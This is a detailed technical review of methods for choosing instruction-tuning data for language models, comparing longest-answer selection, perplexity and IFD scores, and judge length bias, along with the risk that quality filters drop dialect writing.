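Alpaca contains 52,002 instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated in 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Its faults include wrong answers, empty answers and requests for pictures that a text model can't draw. Two projects from the same year suggested that a small, clean dataset might work better. AlpaGasus used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate every Alpaca example out of 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. LIMA used a separate set of 1,000 examples assembled by hand, with 750 taken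 from web forums, partly by votes, and 250 written by the researchers.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a much cheaper rule. They kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers and fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama-2-7B on those alone. They also fine-tuned the same model on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus ratings, and on LIMA. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions, reading each pair in both orders. The model trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. It also beat the other two models, and the results were similar when Google's PaLM-2 was the judge.

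At about the same time, *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) tested the same rule on the same pretrained model. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the 1,000 longest answers to the one trained on the full dataset by 68% to 20%, and to the one trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest by 63% to 20%.

The two experiments gave the small dataset very different amounts of training. Zhao and colleagues made fifteen passes through each set of 1,000 examples but only three through the full dataset, and they limited examples to 2,048 tokens in the small sets and 512 in the full dataset. Kopiczko and colleagues later showed that repeating a small dataset can help a great deal by itself, so this comparison is not entirely fair to the full dataset. Shen used three passes and the same settings for both datasets, and training on the longest answers still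 gave better results, with about 23 updates compared with about 1,200 for the full dataset.

The results were less one-sided with other pretrained models and tests. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the percentage of 805 instructions on which an automatic judge picks the model's answer over GPT-4-Turbo's. The MT-Bench score is the average grade, from 1 to 10, that GPT-4 gives the model's answers in 80 multi-turn conversations. All numbers are from Zhao and colleagues.

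| Training data | AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B | AlpacaEval, Llama-2-13B | AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 3.90 | 3.42 | 3.74 | 5.40 | 5.35 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 2.69 | 4.87 | 4.91 | 3.63 | 4.70 | 6.06 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 5.64 | 6.76 | 3.95 | 5.18 | 6.18 |
| Longest 1,000 | 3.16 | 4.80 | 7.13 | 3.96 | 5.32 | 5.80 |

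Training on the longest answers gave the best score in three of the six columns, in one of them by only 0.01. On Llama-2-13B, it did worse than training on LIMA on AlpacaEval and slightly worse than training on the full dataset on MT-Bench. Some of the differences are tiny. The rise from 2.74% to 3.16%, for example, is equivalent to about three extra wins in 805.

On Llama-2-7B, a random 1,000 examples gave the same MT-Bench grade as all 52,002, so the random 1,000 are a more informative baseline than the full dataset. With PaLM-2 as the judge, the model trained on the longest answers won 72.1% of comparisons and the model trained on random ones won 9.9%. On WizardLM, a set of 70,000 more complex machine-written examples, the win rates were closer, at 39.7% and 31.2%. Shen also found a smaller advantage on WizardLM, where the 1,000 longest answers gave a worse model than the full dataset,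 but the 4,200 longest gave a better one. Choosing the longest answers probably works best on a dataset like Alpaca, in which many answers are very short.

Neither experiment matched the number of tokens, so part of the advantage over random examples may simply come from having more training material.

### Factual tests and reasoning

Judges could prefer a model that had lost knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues also ran four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on either the longest answers or the AlpaGasus selection raised this by about a point. The full Alpaca dataset barely changed it, and the hand-made LIMA dataset raised it to 55.9%.

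Shen's benchmark results suggest that training on long answers may help most when a model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. On seven tests that don't require long pieces of writing, the model fine-tuned on the longest 1,000 examples averaged 49.9%, against 47.9% for a random 1,000 and 46.2% for the full dataset. More than half of the lead over the random set comes from the two tests with written reasoning. On one of these, a collection of hard problems called BBH, the pretrained model scored 39.6%. Fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples lowered this to 35.2%, while fine-tuning on the longest raised it to 41.3%.

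Long answers may therefore help partly because they don't teach the model to skip its working. The pattern was the same on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, where training on random examples gave 32.1% on BBH and training on the longest gave 40.3%. On WizardLM there was hardly any difference, perhaps because its ordinary answers are already long enough.

### Information in long answers

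Zhao and colleagues suggest that a long answer contains more to learn. They point out that the training loss falls more slowly on the longest answers than on random or short ones. This fits their idea but doesn't prove it, since text can be hard to predict without being useful.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Their dictionary had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active on any one token. Across texts from Alpaca, the correlation between a text's length and its number of active features was 0.92.

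This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every additional token is another chance to activate new features. If each token activated 128 features at random, a 50-token text would activate about 6,200 different features and a 500-token text about 51,000, even if both were gibberish. The finding suggests that Alpaca's long answers aren't mostly repetition, since repeating a sentence would add few new features. To show that they are richer, a study would need to compare features per token or use texts of equal length.

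### Judges that favour detail

A simpler explanation is that the judges are biased toward long answers. Both experiments used the standard judging prompt, whose criteria are "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", so an answer could score higher for being detailed. The AlpaGasus filter instead used GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of accuracy. A correct one-word answer can get full marks from that filter but lose to a paragraph in the test. This may be why most of the 1,000 longest answers had an AlpaGasus rating of only 3.5, and why the two selections hardly overlap.

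Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of separating quality from length:

- They prevented the models trained on the full dataset and on AlpaGasus from ending an answer before the 150th token, which brought their answers to about the same length as those of the longest-answer model. Both judges still preferred the longest-answer model. This test is rather harsh on the other two models, since a model that has to keep going after it has finished will tend to produce padding.
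- With Mistral-7B, they adjusted the prompts instead. Asking the full-dataset model for several paragraphs gave answers of 197 tokens on average, against 184 for the longest-answer model, which the judges again preferred.
- They doubled the maximum answer length on AlpacaEval. The average answer grew from 1,810 to 2,290 characters, and the win rate slipped from 3.16% to 3.11%.
- They had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the 1,000 training answers. The win rate rose to 6.00%, although the model's own answers became slightly shorter.

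The comparison with LIMA is also useful, because the longest-answer model and the LIMA model wrote answers of similar length without any intervention. In 425 human judgements, people told to ignore length preferred the longest-answer model to the full-dataset model 71% of the time.

Shen checked GPT-4's judgments by reading 50 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred the longest-answer model to the full-dataset model. In 33 pairs, both answers met the instruction about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, which Shen agreed was more helpful for its detail. GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because of its detail in only four pairs. But Shen was the only person who checked the pairs. The sample also included only wins for the longest-answer model, so it can't show how often GPT-4 wrongly marked down a detailed answer or how often the full-dataset model deserved its wins.

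One of the 33 pairs suggests that the check was too lenient. The instruction was to put the magazine *Inc.* into one of about eight listed categories. The full-dataset model answered "Business News". The longest-answer model described the magazine's subjects, publication schedule and circulation, but named none of the listed categories. GPT-4 gave the first answer 7 and the second 9, remarking that nobody had asked for the extra information but it added to the "richness" of the response.

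Shen then removed the mention of level of detail from the judging prompt and told GPT-4 not to let length influence its evaluation. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94.17% of the time. Shen concludes only that the choice of prompt doesn't bias the results, and acknowledges that GPT-4 itself could be biased. A bias that instructions couldn't remove would produce the same verdicts under both prompts.

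The clearest sign of length bias comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who selected 5,000 WizardLM examples in several ways and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on each selection. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the longest answers had a raw win rate of 5.86%, compared with 4.91% for the model trained on examples chosen by Repr Filter, which skips examples too similar to those already selected. After a statistical adjustment to estimate the win rate if the two answers were equally long, the Repr Filter model led by 9.55% to 7.04%.

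Judges don't always prefer longer answers, though. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, had GPT-4 compare how two fine-tuned models answered WizardLM's test instructions, and the answers it preferred were 7% shorter on average. A preference for longer answers probably explains part of the rule's success with judges, but it can't explain the gains on tests with fixed answers, such as BBH.

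### Stories, emails and essays

Length could also be a proxy for the type of task. Some instructions need longer answers than others, so filtering by length also changes the mix of instructions. Shen parsed the instructions of the 1,000 longest examples and found that 70% had "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" as the main verb. Shen doesn't give the share for all of Alpaca, so the size of the shift is unknown.

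If choosing the longest answers helped only by selecting writing tasks, it should stop helping once the mix of tasks is fixed. The evidence is thin and mixed. Zhao and colleagues tried the rule on Open-Hermes, which has about a million examples from many sources. Llama-2-7B scored 4.06 on MT-Bench when trained on 1,000 random examples and 4.18 when trained on the 1,000 longest. Taking the longest answers from each source in proportion to its size raised the score to 4.31, so the advantage remained when the mix of sources was held fixed. However, a source is only a rough substitute for a task type, and MT-Bench has only 80 conversations.

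Guo and colleagues came closer to holding the tasks constant. They used GPT-3.5 to sort Alpaca into 18 categories and took the longest answers in each, matching the category shares of a 5% selection they had made by another method. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained on these answers got a winning score of 1.028 on WizardLM's test instructions, apparently against the same model trained on all of Alpaca. A score of 1 is a draw, so 1.028 is equivalent to about six more wins than losses in 218 comparisons. Shen's unrestricted selection had scored 1.45, though with a larger model and a wider set of instructions.

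A cleaner test would compare the 1,000 longest answers with 1,000 random ones with the same mix of verbs. The task explanation also doesn't easily explain the reasoning results, since training on stories and emails isn't an obvious way to keep a model good at logic problems.

### Selection with shorter answers

Later work suggests that at least some of the rule's benefits don't require the very longest answers. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proposes ITERIT, which chooses a new 5% of the data before each training pass. It favours answers that are still hard for the model to predict given the instruction, and answers whose wording is informative and differs from that of examples already chosen. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for Llama-3-8B.

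| Dataset | Full dataset | Longest 5% | ITERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.41 | 57.84 | 58.74 |
| Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 | 53.61 | 59.97 | 62.20 |
| WizardLM | 56.61 | 59.75 | 60.29 |
| Dolly | 55.81 | 59.14 | 58.82 |

On Alpaca, ITERIT selected shorter answers and got a slightly higher average than the longest answers, and the two tied on MixEval, a benchmark of realistic user questions. Jia and colleagues report that about half of the examples in the combined selections appear in both, which means two thirds of each selection if they are the same size. On a stronger pretrained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the choice hardly mattered, with averages of 65.17 for all of Alpaca, 66.49 for the longest answers and 66.43 for ITERIT.

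Deita, another method in the comparison, picked answers somewhat shorter than Alpaca's average and still scored 53.49, well above the full dataset's 47.41. So a good part of the improvement doesn't depend on length. Jia and colleagues did not include a random 5% sample, which might have shown how much of the improvement comes from using less data.

Yang and colleagues used their autoencoder to build two selection methods. SAE-GreedSelect adds an example if it activates features that the selection doesn't yet cover, and SAE-SimScale adds an example if its features don't overlap too much with those already covered. They tested both methods on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which Llama-2-13B met every requirement after training on Alpaca examples.

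| Selection | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answers | 19.41 | 21.81 | 21.99 |
| Longest instructions | 18.30 | 30.31 | 27.36 |
| SAE-GreedSelect | 26.80 | 29.76 | 26.99 |
| SAE-SimScale | 23.48 | 28.84 | 29.02 |

Training on all of Alpaca gave 36.23%, better than every selection. The new methods clearly beat the longest answers here, but on the smaller Llama-2-7B the longest answers were slightly ahead of both at 1,000 examples. Yang and colleagues don't report how long their selected answers are. Both methods still use length to some extent, because they go through the examples in order of instruction length, longest first.

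Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on 5,000 WizardLM examples chosen by SAE-GreedSelect reached a length-adjusted win rate of 22.81% on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.04% when it was fine-tuned on the longest answers. The result is hard to interpret because it exceeds the 19.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI's commercial model, while the selection methods barely differed on knowledge benchmarks.

ProDS, the method of Guo and colleagues, requires a target use for the model. It takes a small sample of the target instructions, has GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers to them, and calculates which changes to the model would favour the answers GPT-4 chose. It then selects the training examples that push the model in the same direction. The selected Alpaca answers were shorter than those from a filter based on the difficulty of predicting the answer, which is consistent with GPT-4's slight preference for brevity on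 the target instructions. The 5% selection scored 1.056, against 1.028 for long answers with the same mix of tasks, a difference of about six net wins in 218. ProDS therefore matched long answers with shorter ones, but it took several hours of computation on Alpaca that counting tokens doesn't need.

### Short answers and knowing when to stop

Suppose a dataset contains two examples. In one, the question is whether 91 is prime, and the answer is "No, it is 7 times 13." In the other, the prompt is a request for a blog post about the benefits of walking, and the 300-word answer includes two invented statistics. The longest-answer rule keeps the blog post and drops the arithmetic example, even though the arithmetic answer is correct and its closed question needs nothing longer.

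Fine-tuning also trains the model on when to end an answer. Every training answer finishes with a special end token, and fine-tuning makes this token more probable in the places where it occurs. In the 1,000 longest answers, it occurs only after a long stretch of text, so the data contains no examples of stopping after one sentence.

On the same 805 instructions, Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 1,810 characters after training on the longest answers in Alpaca and 586 after training on the whole dataset. It is unclear whether the extra text was unwanted, because some instructions call for a long answer.

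Training on the longest answers also made the model worse at following exact requirements, which IFEval measures. The model trained on the 1,000 longest answers scored 19.41%, compared with 36.23% for the one trained on the full dataset. Much of that drop probably comes from using so few examples, since scores also fell with the other sets of 1,000. But using the 5,000 longest answers raised the score by less than three points, and a model trained on 5,000 examples selected by SAE-SimScale scored seven points higher. Since those two sets were the same size, the choice of examples must explain the gap.

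The multiple-choice benchmarks show no loss on closed questions, but such tests usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, so the model never has to produce a short answer and stop. The magazine example shows that a model trained on the longest answers can miss a closed question entirely, though it is a single case. Zhao and colleagues also tested summarisation, where training on the longest answers worked about as well as training on the AlpaGasus selection. Those summaries were of long reports and meetings, so they are weak evidence about one-line answers.

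The loss of brief, correct answers and the risk that longer answers leave more room for invented facts are both inferences from how the rule works. Zhao and colleagues do print one example of invention, a Swiss travel plan that recommends a nonexistent "famous Meierihne cheese", which they attribute to the pretrained model's limited knowledge. Researchers could test both inferences directly by asking the models closed questions, specifying the form of the answer, and counting the errors and the words that follow the correct answer.

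## Perplexity and two opposite rules for choosing instruction data

Scoring a dataset by perplexity takes more compute than counting words, but it needs only one pass through the data and no training. Predictable answers should be easy for a model to learn, but it may have little left to learn from them. Builders have drawn opposite rules from this and report better models with both. Some keep the answers the model already predicts well, hoping also that it will forget less of what it has learned, while others keep the answers it predicts poorly.

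### Instruction-following difficulty

The best-known score for finding hard examples is instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$, it divides the answer's perplexity given the instruction by its perplexity alone:

$$\text{IFD}(y\mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

If the score is close to 1, the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer. If it is above 1, the instruction makes the answer less predictable, which usually means that the two don't belong together. The method discards those examples and keeps the highest scores among the rest. Here are three invented examples:

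| Answer | Perplexity with instruction | Perplexity alone | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| A sentence with its spelling corrected | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| A list of rare names | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |

Given the story and the corrected sentence, a low-perplexity rule keeps the sentence and the IFD rule keeps the story. The list of names shows that high perplexity is not the same as high IFD. It is by far the least predictable answer, only because names are hard to predict, but the instruction still halves its perplexity.

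IFD has a connection with length that is easy to miss. If the instruction raises the log-probability of the whole answer by $I$, and the answer has $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{IFD} = e^{-I/N}$$

With $I = 20$, a 20-token answer scores 0.37 and a 200-token answer scores 0.90. In a long story, the instruction mostly helps predict the opening, since the text itself reveals the topic after a paragraph or two. So IFD probably favours long answers, which the filter in the previous section explicitly favoured.

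*From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score as a ratio of average losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changed it to the ratio of perplexities given above. The two versions can rank examples differently. An answer with perplexities of 2 and 3 scores 0.67 by the newer formula and 0.63 by the older one. An answer with perplexities of 20 and 40 scores 0.50 by the newer formula and 0.81 by the older one.

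### Results for hard examples

In the 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it some ability to follow instructions. They used this model to score the Alpaca dataset, then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA-7B on the 5% of examples with the highest IFD. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers above those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. Human judges also favored the 5% model. On 100 instructions, with three judges voting on each, it won 49 times, lost 26 and tied 25.

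This study did include random selection, and models trained on a random 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca all did worse than the full-data model, as judged by ChatGPT. Models trained on the answers with the highest perplexity given the instruction also did much worse than the full-data model, and those trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores did worst of all. Dividing by the answer's perplexity without the instruction therefore seems to matter a great deal.

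The most common tasks among the top and bottom 5% of scores show what the filter removes. The most common in the top 5% are "write story" (119 times) and "generate story" (98), followed by generating lists and explaining concepts. The most common in the bottom 5% are "rewrite sentence" (155) and "edit sentence" (89), along with changing, classifying and translating sentences. The answer to an editing task mostly repeats words from the instruction, so it is very predictable given the instruction, whether or not the model can edit well. Li and colleagues argue that creative tasks require deeper understanding. But a model that isn't trained on editing or classifying could get worse at both, and judges who compare answers to open-ended questions might not notice.

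Tests with fixed answers gave mixed results. The 5% model gained 11 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, but lost 5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The MMLU score also fell with Llama-2-7B, from 47.0% to 44.2%, but rose slightly with Llama-2-13B.

More recent models show a similar split. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the top 10% by IFD from two datasets, WizardLM and a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, all four models clearly beat the versions trained on the full datasets. On benchmarks, the Alpaca selection raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 47.5% to 53.4% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, but lowered it from 40.9% to 35.5% on BBH. With the WizardLM selection, its scores fell on both benchmarks.

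Part of the judges' preference seems to be for longer answers. With WizardLM data, IFD selection raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate of both models but lowered the length-adjusted rate, from 14.8% to 12.8% for Llama and from 10.8% to 9.9% for Mistral. The main comparison also lacks a baseline trained on a random 10% of the data.

Han and Huang then asked whether hard examples are good teaching material in another sense. They placed each example in a prompt as a demonstration and measured how much it lowered the IFD of related examples. The top 10% by this measure and the top 10% by IFD had 10.1% of their examples in common on the Alpaca data and 14.4% on WizardLM. Two random selections would share 10%. (Over the full datasets, the two rankings had correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative.)

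### Results for predictable data

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for choosing low-perplexity data. It covers 1,059 training runs with twelve base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten English datasets of conversation, code, maths and older language tasks. The main analysis compares how much ten of the models improved on twelve benchmarks after training on 1,000 examples from each dataset. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model generally gave larger improvements. Improvement correlated only modestly with the average length of a dataset's texts, and hardly at all (0.11) with its similarity in topic to the benchmarks.

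The correlation is across whole datasets, so it doesn't show that the most predictable examples within a dataset are the best ones. It is also based on only ten datasets, which differ in many ways. Alpaca and UltraChat, both written by language models, helped most consistently. FLAN, a collection of older tasks with terse answers, made most benchmark scores worse. If terse answers have high perplexity, FLAN's three subsets alone could produce much of the correlation.

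The comparison with length may be unfair too. The average length listed for FLAN's reading-comprehension subset is 262 words, which must include the passages, because the answers are usually a few words long. If Harada and colleagues used the same lengths in their analysis, they didn't test answer length.

A more direct test keeps the instructions fixed. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) propose GRAPE, which collects several answers to each instruction and keeps the one that is most probable under the base model. They applied it to the public training data of two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which have different answers to many of the same instructions. This gave 350,400 instructions and about 1.03 million answers. The table shows average scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

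| Base model | Likeliest answer | Random answer | Least likely answer | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.9 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.6 | 44.8 |

The paper labels the least likely answers "Highest", presumably meaning highest perplexity. The comparison is well controlled because the likeliest, random and least likely sets have the same questions and the same number of examples. The sets rank in the same order for all three models. For Llama, most of the gain over random answers came from AlpacaEval, maths and code, while BBH and MMLU improved by only about a point each.

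As printed, the GRAPE formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added token. A 100-token answer with a perplexity of 3 is more probable than a 200-token answer with a perplexity of 2, so the rule could choose short answers instead of predictable ones. The trained models show no sign of this, perhaps because the code averages over tokens. The models' raw AlpacaEval win rates rose more than their length-adjusted ones, which suggests that their answers were longer than those of the models trained on random answers.

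An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 problems in maths, code and logic, with correct answers from several models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 after training on the most likely answers. It averaged 38.8 with answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest teacher, and 31.7 with three times as many randomly chosen answers.

A model should find its own answers highly predictable, but they don't necessarily make the best training data. Zhang and colleagues trained each base model on answers written by an already fine-tuned copy of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 with these answers and 36.8 with the original dataset, and the other two models lost four to five points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of variety in the answers. GRAPE avoids this problem by choosing among answers written by other, mostly stronger, models.

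Perplexity can also favour the wrong style of answer. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compared different ways of having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training answers to the same questions. Mistral-7B reached 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on answers that Claude wrote without step-by-step instructions. But the second set had the lower perplexity, 1.96 against 2.09, so selecting for low perplexity would have picked the worse training data.

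Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, measures how closely an answer resembles the student's own way of writing. The student first answers some of the questions itself. Each candidate answer then gets a perplexity score, with the prompt including one of the student's answers to a different question as an example of style. This reversed the order in the GSM8K case, with step-by-step answers scoring 2.26 and Claude's 2.45. Scoring 50 samples was enough to choose a method for each task. Average accuracy over all tasks was 64.2%, 0.7 points better than using the best single method everywhere and 1.2 points better than the average method.

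### Keeping the middle

If easy examples teach little and the hardest ones are often mistakes or oddities, a builder could keep the middle of the ranking. Zhang and Gross (2026) do this in *PPL-Factory* when they keep only a small share of the data. For maths problems, their score combines the average surprisal of the written reasoning with that of the final answer, which gets half the weight. To keep 10% of the data, they take 20% from the middle of the ranking and draw half of it at random. When they can keep most of the data, they instead remove the hardest examples, meaning the least predictable ones.

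The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 57.5% before this training and 71.4% after training on the full dataset.

| Share of data | PPL-Factory | Random | Closest to the median | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.9 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| 5% | 69.6 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| 10% | 70.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 59.7 |

High perplexity did worse than random selection at every size here. The size of the middle band's advantage is less clear. Its lead over random selection is 4.6 points here but 2.6 in another table in the same paper, which reports 67.3% for PPL-Factory at 10% and 64.7% for random selection with the same model.

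The paper's abstract reports that the 10% of the data chosen by PPL-Factory beat the full dataset by 0.9 points on GSM8K and by 4.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems. These numbers come from the 3-billion-parameter model, for which a random 10% also beat the full dataset on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, PPL-Factory scored 62.8%, random selection 62.6% and the full data 61.9%, so using less data accounted for 0.7 of the 0.9 points. On MATH, the corresponding scores were 32.0%, 28.8% and 27.2%, so the selection method accounted for 3.2 of the 4.8 points.

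### Perplexity against coverage

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether selecting difficult examples helps fine-tuning. They compared five measures of difficulty with random selection on three sets of everyday-reasoning questions, using Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. None of the five, which included high perplexity, reliably beat random selection. Another of the five, pointwise usable information, is closely related to IFD. It compares how probable the answer is under two copies of the model, one fine-tuned with the questions and one without them.

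They then trained OLMo-2-7B on subsets of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of task. The table shows scores on BBH and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Training on the whole sample gave 48.5 on BBH and 45.9 on HumanEval.

| Selection | BBH, 1% | BBH, 5% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
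| Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 40.2 |

When the model was trained on only 1% of the data, or 500 examples, chosen for high perplexity, its scores on BBH and HumanEval collapsed. With more data, choosing by high perplexity matched random selection on BBH and usually did worse on code. The model probably didn't lose knowledge at 1%, because it scored 61.6 on MMLU, slightly better than with random examples. MMLU only requires choosing among options, while BBH and HumanEval require written reasoning or a working program, so the 500 hardest examples may have taught the model to answer in an unhelpful form.

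The "coverage" row is the researchers' own method. It groups the examples by the model's internal representation of them, with one group for each example to be kept, and picks an example at random from each group. The researchers also tried picking the example with the highest perplexity from each group, which didn't improve results and made them worse at small budgets. Both versions cover the same groups, so poor coverage can't be the only problem with high perplexity.

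Pandia and colleagues also measured how much each selection's mix of examples differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. However, they calculated these correlations across selections of different sizes. A larger selection resembles the full dataset more closely and also gives the model more to learn from, so size alone would produce some of the correlation.

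The study is strong evidence against keeping the least predictable answers, which Li and colleagues also found to work badly in 2023. It is weak evidence about the other rules because it didn't test low perplexity or IFD itself.

### How far the two rules conflict

Much of the contradiction arises because the two methods choose between different things. GRAPE keeps every question and picks the answer with the lowest perplexity, which is the one closest to how the model already writes. IFD chooses between questions, so dropping a predictable answer also drops a task, which the model may have mastered already. A builder could in principle do both by selecting questions that are still hard for the model and then the lowest-perplexity answer to each, but none of these experiments tried that. The next section covers the rank-surprisal ratio, a score designed to balance the two aims within a single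 answer.

The number of examples selected explains some of the remaining differences. Examples ranked close together tend to be similar, so a model trained on only a few hundred of them may never see whole categories of task. That fits the collapse at 1% of Tülu 3, and PPL-Factory's better results when it drew at random from a wide band instead of taking the examples nearest the median. But IFD did well with only 5% of Alpaca, selecting most noticeably stories, lists and explanations. The judges' test questions were also largely open-ended, so this narrow selection may have covered what the test required.

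The choice of scoring model seems to matter less for IFD than one might expect. *Superfiltering* used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for Llama-2-7B, which made scoring about twenty times faster. The two models' IFD rankings correlated at 0.68 on Alpaca and 0.80 on WizardLM. Their top 5% selections from Alpaca shared only 28% of their examples, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but GPT-4 judged Llama models trained on either selection better than one trained on all the data. Since two largely different sets both worked, the exact examples can't matter much, and the benefit probably comes from the type of example that IFD selects.

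A larger scoring model didn't always agree better with Llama. On Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, the overlap was 24% for GPT-2 and 18% for GPT-2-XL, which is twelve times the size. Raw perplexities differ greatly in scale between models, whereas IFD scores have a similar range. A fixed perplexity cut-off chosen with one model would therefore keep a different amount of data with another. GRAPE needs to score answers with the model being trained, because its purpose is to find answers that suit that model.

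The choice of rule also depends on whether the model is learning new knowledge or only a way of answering. The results in favour of predictable data mostly come from models learning how to present knowledge they acquired in pretraining. Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage in using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000, which would be surprising if the models were learning many new facts. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own repair manuals, the part numbers and unusual procedures have high perplexity because the model hasn't learned them. A low-perplexity filter would remove the material the company most wants to teach. A high-perplexity filter would keep that material, but it would also keep typing errors and garbled pages.

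### Writers whose text is hard to predict

A language model trained mostly on edited standard English predicts other kinds of English less well. Suppose a dialect's spelling and grammar add 0.3 to the average surprisal of an answer without changing its content. The answer's perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, so an answer that would have scored 4 in standard English scores 5.4. A filter that keeps low-perplexity answers will therefore remove dialect answers more often than standard ones with the same content. The same applies to unusual genres, such as experimental poetry or the shorthand of a specialised online community.

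IFD, by contrast, stays the same if the dialect multiplies both perplexities by 1.35. If the instruction is in the same dialect, it makes the dialect in the answer more predictable, so the perplexity with the instruction rises less than the perplexity without it, and the score falls. The filter would then be more likely to drop conversations held entirely in dialect. The older formula uses the ratio of losses. Multiplying both perplexities by 1.35 adds 0.3 to each loss, which moves that ratio up towards 1 and makes the filter more likely to keep the answer.

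These are calculations. The direct evidence about who gets filtered out concerns pretraining data, which is selected from enormous numbers of web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-3's quality filter, a classifier that gives higher scores to web pages resembling a reference collection of supposedly good text. They applied a version of it to articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to count as high quality. The filter's scores also didn't agree with other reasonable standards, such as factual accuracy or literary awards.

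In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions by website creators and used them to identify the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten common quality and English-language filters over the sites. Some of the quality filters acted largely as topic filters, and the English-language filters could miss English from some parts of the world. A builder who removes "low-quality" pages may therefore unintentionally remove pages from certain occupations and regions.

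Neither study measured a filter for fine-tuning data, and a classifier trained on reference text is not the same as a perplexity score. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) give some reason to distinguish the two. They showed GPT-4 pretraining documents with extremely high or low perplexity, asked it to explain why, and turned the explanations into 14 criteria, including accuracy, professionalism and consistency of language and style. A smaller model then rated 447 billion tokens of text by these criteria. Although the criteria came from explanations of perplexity, the ratings had only a low correlation with it. A filter based on ratings could therefore exclude different writers than a perplexity filter would, and a preference for professional, consistent writing could separately count against dialect. DataMan also considers each document's source and subject when selecting data,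 which helps preserve the range of topics but doesn't ensure that different groups of writers remain within each topic.

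## Length, surprisal and teacher strength tested on the same maths solutions

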